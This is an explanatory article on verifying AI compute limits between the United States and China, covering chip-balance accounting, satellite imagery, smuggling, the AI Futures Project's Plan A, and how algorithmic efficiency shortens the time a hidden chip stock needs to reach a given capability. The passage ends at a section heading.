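# Compute verification, robot permits and research metering in AI governance

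## Why rival states would limit AI by counting things

Compute verification means checking how much computing capacity a state or company has for artificial intelligence (AI), and how it uses that capacity, without relying on its word. AI policy researchers propose it as the basis for agreements to slow the development of advanced AI, especially between the United States and China. Two other proposals often go with it: a cap on the number of robots, with permits that owners can trade, and rules that measure AI research or open it to outsiders.

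Compute verification, robot permits and research metering all respond to a problem older than AI. Two rival states may each prefer going slowly, with time to make the technology safe, to racing. But a pledge to slow down is worth little if either can break it in secret, because the one that keeps it falls behind. In an invented example, a state gets 3 if both go slowly, 1 if both race, 4 if only it races, and 0 if only the other does. When nobody can see cheating, each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and both get 1. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough that the other side starts racing again and the cheat ends up with 1, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. A state then does better by keeping the pledge once *p* exceeds one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors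 would have to catch more than seven cheats in nine.

The numbers look different to a state that expects an unsafe victory to be a disaster for the winner too. Let racing alone be worth only 2. Neither side would then cheat if it were sure of the other, but with these values a state still races if it puts the chance of the other's honesty below one half. Here inspection works by reassurance more than by deterrence. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim in these terms: an arms control deal under which both countries can take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Donald Trump's remark in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", which appears in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times, fits the harsher first version better. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

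In either version, the agreement depends on what each side can find out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines *verifiability* as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. Whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on it.

### The units and the parties

Compute is the computing capacity that goes into building and running AI. One can count it in chips or in arithmetic. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI models perform in enormous numbers. If *N* chips can each perform *R* operations per second, and software keeps them busy for a fraction *u* of the time over *t* seconds, the total is

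*C* = *N* × *R* × *u* × *t*.

The H100, a data-centre chip that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak rate of about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision common in AI work. Ten thousand of them, running for 100 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Five thousand would need 200 days to perform the same total. A limit on chips therefore restricts how fast a developer can compute, and it can be converted to or from a limit on total FLOP only if the running time is also specified.

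Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two. The count depends on which features analysts compare. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, so it counts as one H100e on arithmetic alone, but its larger and faster memory lets it run many large models faster.

*Training* changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well. *Inference* runs a finished model to produce output. Verification is difficult in large part because the same chips can do both.

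In an inspection, the *prover* is the party being inspected and the *verifier* is the party inspecting it. In a treaty between two powers, each is both, so each has a reason to want thorough inspections of the other and shallow inspections of itself. Inspections can also reveal secrets unrelated to compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of its own proposal.

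### Why chips

A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and a research idea may fit on a few pages. But a chip exists in one place, has to be manufactured, and needs electricity and cooling. Advanced AI takes tens of thousands of chips, so the sites are large.

Chip production is also concentrated. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A's text but is not a co-author, makes this case in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Few companies can design AI chips (Nvidia in the United States, Huawei in China) or manufacture them (TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States, SMIC in China). The American and Chinese governments could instruct these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and could post inspectors to check that they did. Most existing chips are in data centres that each use as much power as a power plant produces, and many of the others can be traced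 through sales records.

He calls control of the supply "easy", which seems too strong. Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. An export ban is harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has no reason to help enforce an American ban, whereas under a treaty both governments would police the same factories. But smugglers would still exist under a treaty, and a government that wanted a secret reserve could hire them.

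The case for counting chips also depends on advanced AI continuing to need many of them. Better methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so a number of chips that is harmless one year may not be ten years later.

### Stocks, activities, results and intentions

A rule might limit a *stock*, such as the number of chips or robots a country holds. Stocks change slowly and take up space, so an inspector can return a month later and count again. Arms control has mostly worked this way. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

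An agreement might instead limit an *activity*, such as training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets FLOP thresholds for training and would enforce them by tracking chips and checking their use. An activity leaves less evidence than a stock of chips does. A data centre that ran a forbidden training job in March may look the same in April as one that served chatbots all year. The stock still limits the activity, because *N* chips that each perform at most *R* operations per second can perform at most *N* × *R* × *t* operations in *t* seconds. A verifier who knows the number of chips can therefore work out the most computation they could have done, but not what they actually did.

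A *result* is an outcome of AI development, such as a model's ability to write software or design a pathogen, or the pace at which research makes models cheaper. Results are usually what states fear, and some proposals regulate them directly. In Plan A, both countries keep their models under a shared ceiling on capability and raise it together. States can't calculate capability from compute with a formula like the one above, because the capability they get from a given amount of compute depends on algorithmic efficiency, which changes and which rivals have reason to hide. Somebody has to test the model itself, and the tests have errors too.

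*Intention* is the hardest of the four to put into a rule. A count can show that a cluster of undeclared chips exists, but the cluster might be the start of a military programme, a firm's attempt to dodge a fee, or a clerk's mistake. Nor can a count show whether a state means to keep its bargain next year. Friedman bases his criticism of Plan A on this problem in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can help establish that a state has broken an observable obligation, but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The payoff numbers at the start are consistent with his argument, since detection kept the bargain only while the prize for cheating stayed at a certain size, and an inspection regime does not hold that size constant. Counting is still useful because a state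 that wants to stay in the agreement needs to know that it is not being fooled.

### Plan A

"AI 2040: Plan A" is the fullest attempt to combine these tools. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, it has six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The plan is written as a year-by-year story with technical supplements, and the AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

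The two governments first take joint control of new chips and locate an estimated 98.5% of the old ones. They move these chips into monitored data centres, or "whitesites", which each side's auditors may inspect. Companies continue to train and sell models there, under the rising limit on capability. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development when AI reaches the level of the most gifted humans, and they spend roughly a decade using that AI to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

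Even with chip monitoring, one country's economy could outgrow the other's so much that the slower country might prefer to break the deal. If AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output rises more than ninefold in ten years. To limit this growth, Plan A confines AI-driven growth to jointly monitored economic zones and caps robots. Open research addresses the danger that one side privately finds a method that needs only a few hidden chips. Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights" (the trained parameters), as Kokotajlo told Axios.

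Some of this is fiction, but the short list of chip designers and factories, the export licences, the sales records and the data centres too big to hide all exist in 2026. The monitoring equipment is not ready. Astral Codex Ten puts it one to two years away, an estimate from someone who also recommended grants to organisations building it. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* report partial progress on retrofits that would restrict a data centre to inference, and call for more. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment of verification, many essential systems do not yet exist.

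The scenario's politics are more speculative than its engineering. It assumes that the United States makes only good decisions and that other countries act in their own interests. The authors think China would plausibly agree to the limits, since it shares some of the fears and an agreement would turn a race it is losing into a tie. The later chapters, in which AI drives economic growth above 100% a year and a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035, are conjecture that depends on everything before them succeeding.

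The document is also still changing. Timewell (2026), a company blog that tracked its revisions, reported corrections and updated supplements as late as 23 September, so figures cited from the document need a date.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Governments and companies had taken several steps by early December 2026, and none of them capped compute or robots.

Within the United States the steps were voluntary. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each firm to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". Earlier that month Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company, and the news agency ANI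 reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. Such examiners might one day do part of a verifier's job, but the pledges as announced do not give a foreign government anything to inspect.

The United States and China have discussed AI and reached some limited agreements. The first, in November 2024, covered AI in nuclear command and control, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on it with a formal dialogue on military uses. In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave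 the dialogue's agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements left open who would staff the warning channel and what would follow an alert.

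Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. This rule governs an activity that is very hard to observe from outside. The written statements after the talks did not contain it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" with China, but also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A treaty that put foreign inspectors in American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that opposition.

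UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still treated the session as forthcoming and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the session took place.

The only working limit on compute was unilateral and hostile. Bessent said that American licences let Chinese buyers purchase nothing more advanced than the H200 chip, and that few orders were coming in (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips rented in data centres abroad. Beijing objected to both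 the rule and the policy behind it.

These controls may make a later agreement harder to verify. Gulf News reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If more of China's AI runs on Chinese chips, a verifier could learn less from Nvidia's sales records about how many chips China has, and would need more information from Chinese factories.

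## Counting a rival's chips

With the records of the few chip factories and their customers, an inspector can estimate a country's stock on paper before visiting a single data centre. The inspector adds what the country has made and bought, subtracts what it has sold and scrapped, and compares the total with the chips on the racks. As an equation,

*U* = *S* + *P* + *M* − *X* − *R* − *F*.

*S* is the opening stock, *P* production, *M* imports, *X* exports and *R* retirements (chips that have failed or been scrapped). *F* is the number of chips inspectors find at the end of the period, and *U* is the number unaccounted for.

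Suppose a country starts the year with 5 million H100e. It makes 1.2 million, imports 800,000, exports 100,000 and retires 300,000, so it should end with 6.6 million. Inspectors find 6.48 million. The missing 120,000 might be in a secret cluster, or the other figures might be wrong. If the opening stock is uncertain by 5%, production by 1%, imports by 5% and retirements by 20%, the errors are 250,000, 12,000, 40,000 and 60,000. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 260,000, which is more than twice the gap. With an exact opening stock, the error would fall to about 73,000.

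A worse problem with the opening stock is that a country can understate it and the books will still balance. If the country leaves 200,000 chips out of its opening declaration and never shows them to inspectors, *S* and *F* both fall by 200,000 and *U* does not change. Verifiers therefore have to rebuild *S* from what factories made and sellers shipped in earlier years, instead of relying on the country's own figure.

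### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses nearly the same equation. It takes a plant's opening inventory of plutonium or uranium, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and what is still there, and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". It compares this with a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make a first bomb (8 kg for plutonium).

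Much nuclear material is liquid or powder, which operators have to weigh and sample. In large plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the expected measurement error is about 1%. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, that is about 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Chips come in whole units, so two inspectors who count the same rack should agree. The IAEA also counts intact fuel assemblies one by one. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, whereas better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs.

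Nuclear inspectors can also test a declaration chemically. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but IAEA laboratories analyzed samples and found signs that it had separated more. No comparable test exists for chips, but their serial numbers might serve a similar purpose. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers stamped on captured tanks. They estimated that Germany had produced 327 tanks in August 1942, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. German records later showed that the figure was 342.

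The same method would work on chips that a manufacturer numbers in order from 1. If the highest number in a random sample of *k* chips is *m*, the manufacturer has made about *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For example, if the highest number in a sample of 1,000 chips is 799,500, the estimated total is about 800,300. A manufacturer could spoil the estimate by numbering its chips at random, so an agreement would have to prescribe the numbering.

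Iraq's history shows that a balance can help uncover a hidden weapons programme, but also that people can misread gaps in it. In 1995 United Nations inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of bacterial growth medium that Iraq had imported, far more than its hospitals could use. That July, Iraq admitted having had a biological weapons programme. By 2003 inspectors still had gaps in their accounts of Iraq's old chemical weapons, and Washington and London treated these gaps as evidence of hidden stockpiles, which nobody found after the invasion.

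### From the factory to the rack

Factories print chips on silicon wafers 30 cm across. The piece of silicon in an H100, called the die, measures about 8 square centimetres, so roughly sixty fit on a wafer. Some dies fail testing, and factories treat the share that work, the *yield*, as a trade secret. For a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, a 60% yield gives 360,000 chips and a 70% yield gives 420,000. An outsider who knows the number of wafers but guesses the yield wrong by ten points is off by 720,000 chips in a year. An inspector inside the factory can count the finished chips instead.

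Memory makers' records provide a cross-check. An H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make, so their shipments limit how many chips anyone could have completed. But the limit is loose if a company has stockpiled parts. Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before American controls cut off its supply, and a full count would include the chips it could still assemble from them.

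Sales records show where finished chips first went, but Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, who resell them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to track chips after they left the country. The rules have since tightened for some sales. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists requirements that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of its decision to let some chips go to China. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities as a bank would, and show that those customers check their own. They must also certify that the buildings are physically secure, and send chips to an outside laboratory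 that confirms their performance. The rules were made for export policy, but a treaty would need much the same paperwork.

The import term can change quickly when policy does. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), January's licensing reopened a path for H200 sales to China while Congress was taking more interest in restricting remote access to chips. Orders can also be very large. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy export rules, for over $16 billion. Delivery would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s.

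Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* rates the H100 as 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20 on the number formats used in AI. By that measure, 1.3 million H20s equal between 194,000 and 394,000 H100e, so an inspector could count every chip correctly and still be uncertain about the total by a factor of two. It is better to keep the balance by model and serial number and convert to H100e only at the end.

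An agreement also has to specify whether chips count toward the country where they are located or the country of the company using them. A Chinese company can use chips it rents in Malaysia, but they appear in Malaysia's balance. If the treaty counts by location, some of the compute a country can use falls under another government's inspections, and if it counts by user, inspectors need rental contracts as well as customs forms.

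Plan A would require chip buyers and the data centres that host the chips to register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell. Alexander compares the scheme to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspection and record what they sell. He expects chips to be easier to regulate than drugs. This seems right about the burden on industry, but chip inspectors would also have to consider whether the government itself is hiding chips, a problem drug inspectors do not face.

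Ordinary phones and laptops can stay out of the register for now. Their chips are poor substitutes for AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful training run across separate sites reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. At current growth rates, the world's consumer computing power will double by the mid-2030s, and Plan A would reconsider the exemption if production were heading for that level.

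Inspectors on site don't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a declared list is absent, a random sample of *n* entries includes at least one absent chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of detecting that 1% are missing, inspectors have to look for about 300 chips. For 0.1%, they have to look for about 3,000, whether the site holds 50,000 chips or a million. Inspectors must pick the entries themselves and be able to read serial numbers that nobody can transfer from one chip to another. A sample of any size tests only the declared list, so it can't reveal a building that is missing from the register.

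Retired chips are easy to overlook. Operators constantly replace failed chips, and inspectors who take an operator's word that a chip broke can't be sure where it went, so the treaty would need witnesses to the destruction. Failure also reduces hidden stocks. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* wrote that, as they understood it, most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert project that could not replace them. If chips fail at random with an average life of five years, a hidden stock of 500,000 falls to about 184,000 after five years and 68,000 after ten. But the five-year lifetime is a guess, and a project could make its chips last longer by running them less.

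Production is the easiest term to measure once an agreement is in force. Inspectors at the factories can record each new chip after testing, and other inspectors can confirm its arrival at a monitored data centre. These chips soon make up most of the total. If the world's stock doubles every year, chips made before the agreement are a quarter of it after two years, even if none are retired. Early tracking helps for the same reason. At that growth rate, a government that starts tracking chips two years before a treaty will have records for most of the opening stock. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox list chip tracking among the steps policymakers could pursue before any agreement with China.

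### Looking from orbit

Unlike the methods described so far, satellite photographs don't depend on documents or access that the other side at least partly controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to use commercial images, which cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The analyst looks for a large building with a flat, pale roof. Images with a resolution of 50 cm or better also show the equipment around it: substations, rows of backup generators, chillers, and cooling towers with big circular fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

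One of the Federation's two case studies is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".) The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Anyone who relied on its press releases would have counted 100 MW of capacity in the region more than a year too early.

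The other case is Colossus, the American company xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has 200,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, counts the cooling units at such sites and estimates the power supply from the heat they can remove. Its estimate for Colossus was roughly 200–500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. Dividing 300 MW by 200,000 chips gives 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling and the building's other equipment. At that rate, Epoch's range corresponds to about 133,000 to 333,000 chips.

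The error would be larger in a rival's country. An analyst who did not know the chip model could not assume 1.5 kW per chip, and if newer chips did twice as much arithmetic per watt, the same building would hold twice as many H100e. A power estimate also does not distinguish AI chips from the ordinary servers that run websites. The Federation made a more precise estimate by comparing substations. One at Colossus looked about as large as another rated at 150 MW, and the local utility later confirmed that it was also 150 MW. But the Federation knew the other substation's rating only because the utility had published an annotated satellite photograph. Electricity meters would be more accurate than either method, if the rival let inspectors read them.

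Imagery also showed xAI exceeding a numerical limit at Colossus. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation thinks a satellite could have detected the excess as well. A rival government would have to use a satellite, because it could not charter a plane over a Chinese military site.

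Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they show little about the number, type or power consumption of chips. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the images can't show chips indoors, but says they can help check construction and roughly estimate capacity. It also finds them poorly suited to discovering unknown data centres or monitoring ones that have already opened. Its method is for sites of at least 50–100 MW, enough for about 33,000 to 67,000 H100s at 1.5 kW per chip. Smaller sites may occupy existing buildings in cities and have none of the usual visible signs of a data centre.

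Public datasets cover only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers contained an estimated 10–20% of existing systems in April 2025. Its newer database of large data centres, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements, covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025. The two datasets count different things, so the figures do not show a trend. Gaps this large also affect comparisons between countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. If researchers have missed more clusters in China than in America, where permits and utility filings are easier to obtain, the true American share is lower.

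Governments have better satellites than researchers do, and under an agreement they would also have the sales records. Even so, companies and governments would have to close most of the gap between 15% and 98.5% by letting others inspect their records.

### Money and people

Chips are expensive, so large purchases should show up in company accounts. At $40,000 each, 500,000 H100s cost $20 billion. That would be hard to hide in one company's books, but it is only about 2% of the almost $1 trillion that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, companies and governments worldwide will spend on data centres. Auditors can check the number of chips a chipmaker reports by dividing its revenue by its average price, though discounts and sales of networking equipment make the result less accurate. Financial records are least useful against a government that pays from a secret budget, which is the case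 a treaty partner would worry about most.

A covert project needs engineers and electricians, and some of them may reveal what the accounts leave out. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 1,000 people and a chance of one in a thousand each, that is 63% a year. If each person's chance is one in ten thousand, it is less than 10%. Nobody knows *q*, and a state can lower it by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. An agreement could try to raise it by giving staff a private channel to the foreign inspectors and a promise of asylum. Rodriguez and Cox's list of early steps also includes whistleblower protections, but these would be under American law, which can't protect an engineer working in China.

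Informants can also be wrong. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors saw it for themselves the following February. Around the same time, an Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" was describing mobile germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist. An agreement that encourages tips therefore has to give inspectors the right to visit unregistered sites, because otherwise they can't tell true tips from false ones.

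Interviews with staff allow inspectors to compare accounts of where the machines went. These interviews would be far more useful if inspectors could tell who was lying. In Plan A, improved lie detectors eventually make this possible, and they are among the technologies that make both sides very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Current lie detectors are not nearly accurate enough. In a hypothetical example the US National Research Council gave in 2003, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people.

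National intelligence agencies also use intercepted messages, spies and their own satellites, but outsiders can't measure how often the agencies are wrong. The same commenter on *AI 2040* thought espionage was more than 70% likely to expose a covert project. He was arguing for a stricter plan in which the powers dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A hidden cluster would stand out more under that plan than under Plan A, where data centres keep growing.

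Multiplying the miss rates of these checks gives the chance that all of them miss a hidden site only if they fail independently. If satellites miss it with probability 0.6, auditors with 0.8 and informants with 0.5, the product is 0.24. The true chance is probably higher, because the same site can be difficult for all three to detect. An example is a small site in an old building, paid for from a secret budget and run by a few trusted people.

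### Chips already outside the records

Smuggling under the existing export controls gives some idea of how many chips can escape oversight. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, but the range is wide because the trade is hard to observe from outside.

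A second figure comes from Chinese permit documents. Companies planning 39 data centres, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, told local authorities they intended to install some 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Bloomberg, as reported by Tom's Hardware, estimates that this would take more than 14,000 servers, worth billions of dollars on the black market. These purchases were only planned, so they should not be added to the smuggling estimate. The companies named the chip models in the documents, since the rule they were breaking was American and they had little reason to hide the chips from their own government.

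A treaty could therefore still count smuggled chips. If Beijing joined an agreement, it could order the owners to register their chips, and many might do so if Washington promised not to punish them or their suppliers. Without that amnesty, an honest Chinese declaration would also be a list of violations of American export rules. The concern is chips that their owners or government want to keep hidden after the agreement begins.

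Chips smuggled in earlier years also matter less as the world's total grows. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. Even if all 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were as fast as an H100 and still working, they would make up 0.07% of that. Smuggling in 2027 and 2028 would matter much more, because far more chips would be on the market.

### What the 98.5% refers to

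Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of the chips. The estimate comes from a model of how many chips a determined state could hide, described in a supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Timewell names Brendan Halstead as the author who led the modelling. No one has tried such a count, so there are no real results to compare the estimate with.

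The 98.5% figure is ambiguous, and the result changes severalfold depending on how it is read. Astral Codex Ten first applies it to "existing chips" in general. Later it describes the United States as confident that "at least 98.5%" of China's chips are in monitored sites, and supposes that China hides 1.5% of its own compute. "At least" also overstates the certainty of the figure, because the true share could as easily be below the estimate as above it.

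With 200 million H100e in the world, the missing chips would number:

| Share missed | Of the world's 200 million | Of one country's 33 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 million | 500,000 |
| 0.1% (optimistic) | 200,000 | 33,000 |

The second column of figures assumes a country with a sixth of the world's chips, a believable share for China if the United States has most of the rest. It is included because the branch of the scenario with a covert project gives that project about 500,000 H100e. This is only 0.25% of the world's stock, but it is 1.5% of the 33 million H100e such a country would have. The 1.5% therefore most likely means the share of its own chips that a cheating country could hide, though the match may be partly luck. At one point the project's median estimate for a covert project was 1.5 million H100e, which would be 1.5% of a country's chips only if the country owned half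 the world's supply.

If the percentage does apply country by country, it favours the United States more than it appears to. Suppose America has three-quarters of the 200 million, or 150 million H100e. The same 1.5% would leave it with 2.25 million hidden chips, four and a half times China's 500,000. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to demand the same numerical limit on missing chips for both sides. American inspectors would then have to account for 99.67% of their own country's stock to bring the number missing down to 500,000.

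## What uncounted chips could do as algorithms improve

Half a million hidden chips become more dangerous every year, even if their owner never adds another, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. A cluster that is much too small for some capability in 2029 may be large enough in 2034. If better methods cut the requirement sixfold a year, after two years 500,000 H100e can do what 18 million could have done with the old methods, and even a perfect chip count would not show the change.

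### How fast the requirement falls

Analysts express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor, *g*. If *g* is 3 and a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train last year, a model with the same test results takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train this year. Gains from faster and cheaper chips come on top of this.

Analysts estimate *g* by comparing models of similar ability from different years, so they need to know how much compute each one took. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes *g* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

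Text prediction is a poor guide to the capabilities of recent models because they acquire many of their skills in later stages of training. In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues published a method that places models on a single capability scale even if they took different tests. Analysts can then look for later models that reached the same point with less compute. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods do not improve at all, while a factor of 50 would reduce the requirement 2,500-fold in two years.

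Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that the smallest amount of training compute used to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Several things could inflate an estimate like this. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so analysts have to guess it, and some models are tuned to do well on popular tests. Small models also often learn from the output of larger ones, a technique called *distillation*, and their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

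If a covert project can send questions to a legal model and train on the answers, though, distillation reduces the compute it needs by as much as it does for anyone else. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* include finding better ways to bound what a rival could gain from distillation.

A *g* of 3 to 6 seems a reasonable working range, but the evidence doesn't rule out much higher or lower values.

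### The waiting time

Suppose a capability takes *R* chips today, running for some fixed period, and a covert project has *B* chips. After *t* years of improvement the capability takes *R*/*g*^*t* chips. The project can build it once that number has fallen to *B*, which happens when *g*^*t* = *R*/*B*, or

*t* = ln(*R*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

In the branch of Plan A where China cheats, the covert project has 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e. If the capability would require all the world's chips, *R*/*B* is 400. The project would then have to wait about 5.5 years at *g* = 3, or 3.3 years at *g* = 6. The wait reaches 10 years only if *g* stays near 1.8, the slow end of the 2024 paper's interval.

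A ratio of 400 flatters the plan, because no developer has all the world's chips. According to the AI Futures Project, only about half of them go to AI research and development in the scenario, which lowers the ratio to 200. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's modellers makes a narrower comparison and puts the covert project at about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. The waiting times in years are:

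| Yearly gain *g* | *R*/*B* = 400 | *R*/*B* = 200 | *R*/*B* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the covert project gets every advance as soon as anyone makes it, that *g* stays constant, and that the project's chips never wear out.

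To relax the last assumption, suppose chips fail at random after an average of *L* years. The hidden stock then shrinks as the requirement falls, and the wait becomes ln(*R*/*B*) / (ln(*g*) − 1/*L*). With the five-year lifetime that one commenter guessed, and a ratio of 400, the wait rises from 5.5 to 6.7 years at *g* = 3, from 3.3 to 3.8 years at *g* = 6, and from 10 to 15 years at *g* = 1.8. Wear therefore gives inspectors the most extra time when methods improve slowly, but they need it least then because the wait is already long.

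Better counting adds less time than one might expect, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the hidden stock. Suppose inspectors improve until a cheating country can hide only 0.1% of its chips instead of 1.5%. The hidden stock is then 15 times smaller, but the wait grows by only ln(15)/ln(*g*), which is 2.5 years at *g* = 3 and 1.5 years at *g* = 6. Halving the pace of algorithmic progress, measured as ln(*g*), would double the whole wait.

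### Why Plan A's authors expect more than a decade

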